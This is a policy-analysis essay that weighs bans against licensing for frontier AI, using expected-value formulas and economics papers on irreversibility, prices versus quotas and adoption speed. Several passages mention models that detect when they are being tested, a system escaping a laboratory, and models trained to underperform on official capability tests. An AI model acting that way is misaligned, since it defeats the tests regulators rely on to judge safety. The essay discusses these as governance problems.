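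Tegmark answers that most of the benefits can come from controllable tools, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. MIRI's agreement would likewise exempt AI made for a specific purpose. Tegmark would rather build superintelligence safely in 20 years than rush to do it in three.

Under a ban, narrow tools would replace only part of what people lost, whereas refrigerators without CFCs fully replaced the old ones. If a general system could have found a cure ten years earlier, patients would have died because of the delay. Tegmark's case is strong if the chance of disaster is near the 10% that MIRI cites as a common expert view. When pressed in the debate, Ball put it at 0.01%. According to the podcast's host, he later said he had made the number up on the spot because he thinks the concept is unserious.

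### Building it somewhere else

A company could respond to a national ban by moving abroad, or a foreign rival could finish the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Marcus thinks the Sanders-Casar ban would guarantee that the United States is left behind. The bill does direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would take effect whether or not any are reached.

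The CFC treaty had the same problem and partly solved it by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside. An AI treaty could similarly restrict sales of the most advanced chips, because few companies can make them. Aguirre adds that chips can include hardware that reports their location or shuts them down unless a regulator renews permission.

Inspectors could not find a hidden training run by sampling the air, as they can with CFC emissions. They would have to rely on chip records, electricity use and informers, which would all become less useful as training became cheaper. A secret CFC factory also did its damage slowly, so a few years of cheating in eastern China delayed the ozone layer's recovery without preventing it, but one successful secret project might be enough to defeat an AI ban. A strict licence would have the same weakness, since a company could move abroad to avoid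 a demanding examiner.

### Who would be allowed to do the research

Ball's best objection is that satisfying the exit condition would require building at least large parts of a superintelligence and testing them in a restricted setting, because researchers can't learn whether it is safe by speculating about it. If the law allows only an approved group to do this, that group has a monopoly, perhaps run by a cartel of governments.

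MIRI responds to concerns about concentrated power by arguing that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, Scher and colleagues think that between one and ten people might control it, with little public oversight. They would limit abuse of the ban by sharing control between countries and keeping the authorities' powers narrow. This argument should persuade someone who expects such a system soon, but it gives someone who thinks the system is distant or impossible little reason to accept the tracking of chips and researchers, or a council whose first members would be the United States and China. The monitored development project in MIRI's exit conditions could also become the monopoly that Ball fears.

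Research is easier to exempt from a ban on CFCs than from a ban on superintelligence. EPA's *Exemptions from the Class I Phaseout* lists a laboratory exemption from the American phase-out, and a chemist could use a small bottle of CFCs without noticeably harming the ozone layer. A laboratory exemption for superintelligence would permit what defenders of a ban most want to prevent, because the system might escape from the laboratory.

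A ban on training larger models would still leave plenty of safety research to do. Developers can't yet explain many failures of their current models or stop determined users from getting past the safeguards. Researchers could study both problems for years without a stronger model. Some AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do it. MIRI doubts this would work, since an early system might be too weak to solve the problem, and one strong enough to solve it might already be dangerous.

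Even a long record of success with today's models might not carry over to more capable ones. For example, models that often consider whether they are being tested were a much smaller concern a few years ago, and researchers could not have studied the problem properly with only the older models. Governments could lift a ban in steps, allowing a slightly more capable model each time the last one had behaved well. But at each step, somebody would have to decide whether the evidence from one model was good enough to permit the next.

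## Comparing permits and bans when the right safeguards are unknown

A regulator who permits the next AI system is making a bet, and so is a legislature that bans it. Two short formulas show what each bet depends on. Let *B* be the benefit of permitted development, *q* the chance that an approved system is in fact unsafe, and *L* the loss if it is. Officials may be able to limit the loss by withdrawing the system, so let *r* be the share of it that correction recovers. Somebody may also evade a ban by building the system in secret or abroad, so let *x* be the extra chance of the same loss through evasion. Then

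value of a permit = *B* − *qL*(1 − *r*)

value of a ban = −*xL*

The ban's formula has no *B* because nobody gets the benefit while the ban lasts. The numbers below are invented, with *B* = 10 and *L* = 1,000 throughout.

| Situation | *q* | *r* | *x* | Permit | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can recover half the loss | 1% | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Approval is riskier and the loss is permanent | 3% | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
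| Some developers also evade the ban | 3% | 0 | 2% | −20 | −20 |

When wrong approvals are rare and officials can recover half the loss, the permit is the better choice. California's quick suspension of Cruise suggests that the recoverable share, *r*, can be high when one company runs the product and accidents happen in public. Vioxx suggests it can be low even for a product that is easy to withdraw. For published model weights, it is close to zero.

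If *q* rises to 3% and the loss becomes permanent, the permit's expected loss is 20. Either change alone would remove its advantage over the ban. Adding a 2% chance of evasion makes the ban equally bad, because one hidden AI project might cause the whole loss. A strict licence would also drive some developers abroad, so *x* should include only the additional evasion that a ban causes.

Rearranging the formulas shows that a permit is better when

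*q*(1 − *r*) < *B*/*L* + *x*

With the invented numbers, *B*/*L* is 1%. If *L* were a million instead of a thousand, *B*/*L* would be 0.001%, and the choice would depend almost entirely on whether a disaster was more likely through a mistaken approval or through evasion. The same catastrophe could follow from either policy, so people who support a ban because they fear an enormous catastrophe also have to show that approved systems are more likely to cause it than evasion is.

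### Estimating the chance of a wrong approval

An examiner who can't tell which safeguards are adequate also can't know *q*, which is how often she will approve an unsafe system.

The regulator can't learn *q* from experience either. To be 95% confident that *q* was below 1%, she would need about 300 independent approvals without a disaster. Developers release far fewer frontier models than that in a year, and each differs from the last. If *q* were 3%, those 300 approvals would lead to nine disasters on average.

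In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think that people can't list all the disasters frontier AI might cause, which is a more basic problem than missing data. Economists have long distinguished risks with known odds from events that people can list but can't assign odds to. Frontier AI fits neither category, because nobody can assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has imagined. Past disasters are a poor guide because people tend to assume that the worst event they remember is the worst that can happen.

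Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy borrowed from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive material over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner and the wind. For AI, one group would write equally detailed disaster stories, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. They would repeat this regularly, adding to the list of imagined disasters. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain panic as well as complacency, because underwriters could give a vivid but implausible story a low probability. They accept that it can't remove the uncertainty. A legislator could use the estimates to find neglected dangers, but would be unwise to treat them as measurements of *q*.

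Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more hopeful about putting a price on AI risk. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company but says it did not fund the research, proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer owned jointly by the major developers. A fair premium would equal the expected loss, *qL*(1 − *r*), which is 5 when *q* is 1% and officials can recover half the loss. The insurer would then have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But an insurer can lose no more than its capital, so if a catastrophe would exceed that capital, the premium could greatly understate *L*.

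Even with good estimates, how much risk to accept would remain a political decision. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that supporters of risk-based rules mostly don't acknowledge the value judgements in their idea of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes among its unsolved problems how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harms and how to weigh competing aims when many effects are hard to quantify.

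An official might try to avoid probabilities by choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome. If nobody could evade a ban, she would choose the ban, since its value is 0 and a permit's worst outcome is −990. But if there were even a one-in-a-billion chance of evasion, the ban's worst outcome would be −1,000, and she would have to choose the permit. A rule is a bad guide if so small a chance can reverse the choice, so she still has to judge roughly how likely each disaster is.

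### What waiting is worth

A temporary ban can have value that the formulas leave out, because officials may learn something while it lasts. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) found that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs reduces its net benefit in certain important cases, and that an efficient policy would then generally involve "some restriction of the activity". The usual example is wilderness, which an owner can leave alone now and build on next year, but can't restore after building.

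Suppose officials think *q* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.5%, that any loss would be permanent, and that nobody would evade a ban. The average is 0.8%, so a permit today is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Suppose also that a year of research would reveal the true figure. Officials would then issue the permit, worth 9, if *q* is 0.1%, and refuse it if *q* is 1.5%. Waiting is therefore worth half of 9, or 4.5, before subtracting any benefit lost to the delay. A permit today would be equally good only if the delay halved the benefit, from 10 to 5.

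The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision, and stresses that it requires an opportunity to learn. If officials learn nothing from the research, a year later they will face the same average of 0.8% and will have lost a year of benefits.

The original result assumed either an all-or-nothing decision or benefits that rise in a straight line. But developers and regulators can also choose how large a system to build, and some economists have argued that the result often fails for such gradual choices. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the result holds widely and that the real exceptions are rather special. Fisher was defending his own earlier work, but the paper shows that the critics had mistaken some sufficient conditions for necessary ones, so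 the result could still hold without them.

Irreversibility is also hard to define. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A ban can cause irreversible losses too, such as the death of a patient waiting for a drug that AI might have discovered. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest when a mistaken approval would do much greater permanent harm than the delay. That could be true of publishing the weights of a model that gives real help with biological weapons, but is unlikely to be true of running a tax chatbot on the developer's own computers.

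For frontier AI, the argument's weakest assumption is that research during a ban can show which safeguards are adequate, since findings from existing models may not apply to more capable ones. Because the argument depends on learning from such research, it supports a ban with a research programme and a condition for lifting it, not a permanent ban.

### When a fixed limit works better than a price

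Another argument for strict rules comes from *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), in which the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways of controlling an activity when the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost. A tax on pollution fixes the price, so the amount of pollution depends on how expensive it is for companies to cut, whereas a quota fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain. In Weitzman's example, an emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights, and offering airlines a price would be a mistake because too few planes might turn up.

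Weitzman worked out when each method is better. Let *b* be how fast the damage from each extra unit of pollution rises, *c* how fast the cost of each further cut rises, and *σ*² the variance of the regulator's error about that cost. Then, approximately,

advantage of a tax over a quota = *σ*²(*c* − *b*) ÷ 2*c*²

For example, let *σ*² = 4 and *c* = 1. If damage rises steeply, with *b* = 3, the result is −4 and the quota is better. If it rises gently, with *b* = 0.5, the result is 1 and the tax is better.

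For AI, a cap on training compute is a quota, and a charge for each operation would be a tax. If systems became catastrophic just above some amount of compute, the cap would be better, because even a small overshoot would be terrible. However, nobody knows where that point is. If it were equally likely to fall in each tenfold step between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹ operations, each step would add the same expected damage. With compute measured in these steps, *b* would be zero, and the formula would favour a charge. But the government would need an estimate of *L* to set the right charge, and a bankrupt developer could not pay for a catastrophe.

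The formula also assumes that the regulator's errors about costs are unrelated to its errors about benefits, and that costs and benefits follow smooth curves near the chosen amount. A sudden jump in danger breaks the second assumption. Weitzman also did not compare permits with bans. A ban is a quota of zero, but a permit system can include quotas too. His result therefore supports a firm limit where damage rises steeply, but it does not show that the limit should be zero.

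Weitzman pointed out that a regulator can hardly record how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but can easily check which pollution controls the mine uses. He thought this could put a tax at a great disadvantage from the start. An AI regulator is in a similar position, since it can count chips or inspect a lock more easily than it can measure the chance of a catastrophe.

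### How slowly to adopt a dangerous technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may later prove disastrous. In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one occurs, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology at that point can't switch back, and they suffer damage worth one to five times their output.

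In their calculation, by Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to 3% after 40. The least dangerous industries should therefore adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. On the best path, adoption reaches every industry in about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and in almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

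They conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume that damage grows with the technology's capability. A fast-improving technology would then do more harm if it went wrong. Faster growth also makes future output larger, so the output lost to a short delay is relatively small.

The assumption that damage grows with capability seems reasonable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is neutral about risk, and they note that dropping this assumption could change the result considerably. They also assume a single technology whose danger is fixed from the start. Developers replace their best AI models within months, so a year without disaster from one model is weaker evidence about the next, and the 20% might hardly fall. The main dispute is over the assumption that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anybody uses the technology.

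Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied that some harms appear only in real use. To see why this matters, suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 4 in each period. Second-period results count for 90% as much as first-period results. Using the system at once has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in the first period. But using it reveals whether it is harmful, so people continue only if it is safe, which adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63. The total is 0.43, so adopting the system is better than refusing it, despite the expected loss in the first period.

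If people could not stop using the system, the same choice would be worth −0.38. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, a planner who is optimistic about AI should slow down to learn more, while a mildly pessimistic planner may still gain from a limited trial. A staged release is one such trial.

Gans was writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity. For such harms, his argument supports permits with close monitoring. Experience with AI partly confirms it, since months of public use gave METR evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's survey could not. But learning from use does not help if the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe. Officials would then have to rely on laboratory tests, which are less informative when a model detects that it is being tested.

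Gans also recommends paying for research into several ways of building AI. People could then switch to another design if the main one proves dangerous, which would make shutting it down less costly and easier to order.

### When a weak safety rule reduces safety

Some permit rules may be worse than no rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a mathematical game between a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety, the specialist adds more, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, safer products earn more, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

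The table works through their example for a developer and specialist that split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety from the developer | Safety added by the specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

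The minimum safety level of 0.49, just below what the companies had already reached, makes the product slightly less safe. It applies only to the specialist, so the developer can stop spending on safety and leave the specialist to meet the minimum. The specialist then does nearly all the work for almost no profit.

Rules that set a binding minimum for each company avoid this and can make both better off. Without them, the developer can't trust the specialist to do its share after the developer has spent its money.

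The calculation assumes that customers pay for safety, which is doubtful when the victims are outsiders. Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which performance earns money too, and again found that some weak rules backfired. These are calculations rather than observations of real companies, so we can't tell from them how often weak rules backfire in practice. The leading American bills mostly regulate the developer, so they should avoid the mistake in the example. A law that licensed only medical or hiring systems would be more likely to make it, and could raise *q* by encouraging the developer to leave safety to its customers.

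### Designs that combine a permit and a ban

Legislators can ban some AI systems and require permits for others, or use one rule to control exceptions to the other. They can also limit how fast AI systems improve, as the SAFE AI draft would let CAISSI do.

| Design | What legislators must specify | The error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ban above a line, permits below it | The line, the safety standard below it, and when the ban ends | Dangerous systems fall below the line |
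| Ban by default, with exceptions | Who may apply, what need and proof of safety they must show, and when the exception expires | Officials refuse useful systems, or grant so many exceptions that the ban means little |
| Limit on capability growth | The measure of capability, the permitted rate, the starting level and which models count | A series of small, lawful steps reaches a dangerous level |

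Permitting systems below a line and banning those above it can be better than a single rule for everything, because *q* and *r* differ between systems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that systems below the line bring a benefit of 6, with *q* = 0.5% and *r* = 0.5, while systems above it bring 4, with *q* = 3% and *r* = 0. If *L* is 1,000 for both and nobody evades a ban, permits are worth 3.5 below the line and −26 above it. Permitting only the systems below the line is therefore worth 3.5, compared with −22.5 for permitting everything and 0 for banning everything. But if more than about 13% of the dangerous systems fell below the line, a complete ban would be better. Gains in training efficiency could cause that within a few years if the line were a fixed compute threshold.

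Acemoglu and Lensman study a policy like this, which they call a "regulatory sandbox", though the term more often means a supervised trial. Industries where the technology could do less than a stated amount of damage may use it freely, and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some version of the policy is better than no regulation when companies bear only part of the damage they cause. A ban on the most dangerous uses can change which industries adopt the technology first, while a uniform tax can only delay adoption. This matters when the uses that most endanger the public do little harm to the companies themselves. Disinformation, for example, might damage democracy while remaining profitable for a social media platform.

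Regulators need some idea of which uses are most dangerous before they can set the line. Acemoglu and Lensman think it is reasonable to assume they have one, and point to the EU's list of high-risk uses. The assumption is less reasonable for a frontier model, because the same system can write advertisements and attack a computer network. A fixed end date is easier to apply than an exit condition based on safety, but it can arrive before anyone has learned anything.

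A ban with exceptions refuses applications by default, as the CFC treaty did when it exempted only essential uses. Applicants would have to show that society needs the system and that it is safe, so officials should receive fewer applications than under ordinary licensing. Officials applying the CFC treaty could check whether an inhaler had a substitute. Any developer of general-purpose AI can claim that its next system might cure a disease, and nobody can check that claim until the system exists. Legislators could make such claims easier to judge by limiting each exception to a named task and a secure site. They would still need a safety standard for the site, and the limits would rule out the benefits of unplanned uses.

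A limit on how fast capabilities grow requires less knowledge at the start than a fixed cap, because nobody has to identify the dangerous level first. Its main purpose is to give officials time. Suppose models double their score on some measure of capability every three months, and officials need six months to find and correct a fault. By then the newest model scores four times as high as the one they examined. If the law allowed only one doubling a year, the newest model would score about 1.4 times as high. The officials' findings would be more likely to apply to it, and they could correct more mistakes before the losses grew.

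Legislators would need a measure of capability that developers can't easily manipulate, because a company close to the limit might train its model to do badly on the official test. The limit would also have to cover models that a company uses only for its own research, or the fastest progress might happen where officials couldn't see it. The limit could also hold back harmless improvements, such as better translation, if the measure combined them with dangerous skills in one score.

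Slower growth also does not ensure that a system is safe when it reaches a given level. If a model can design a biological weapon after the eighth doubling, a limit of one doubling a year delays that model until the eighth year. Officials would still need the power to stop the model and a test for deciding when to use that power.
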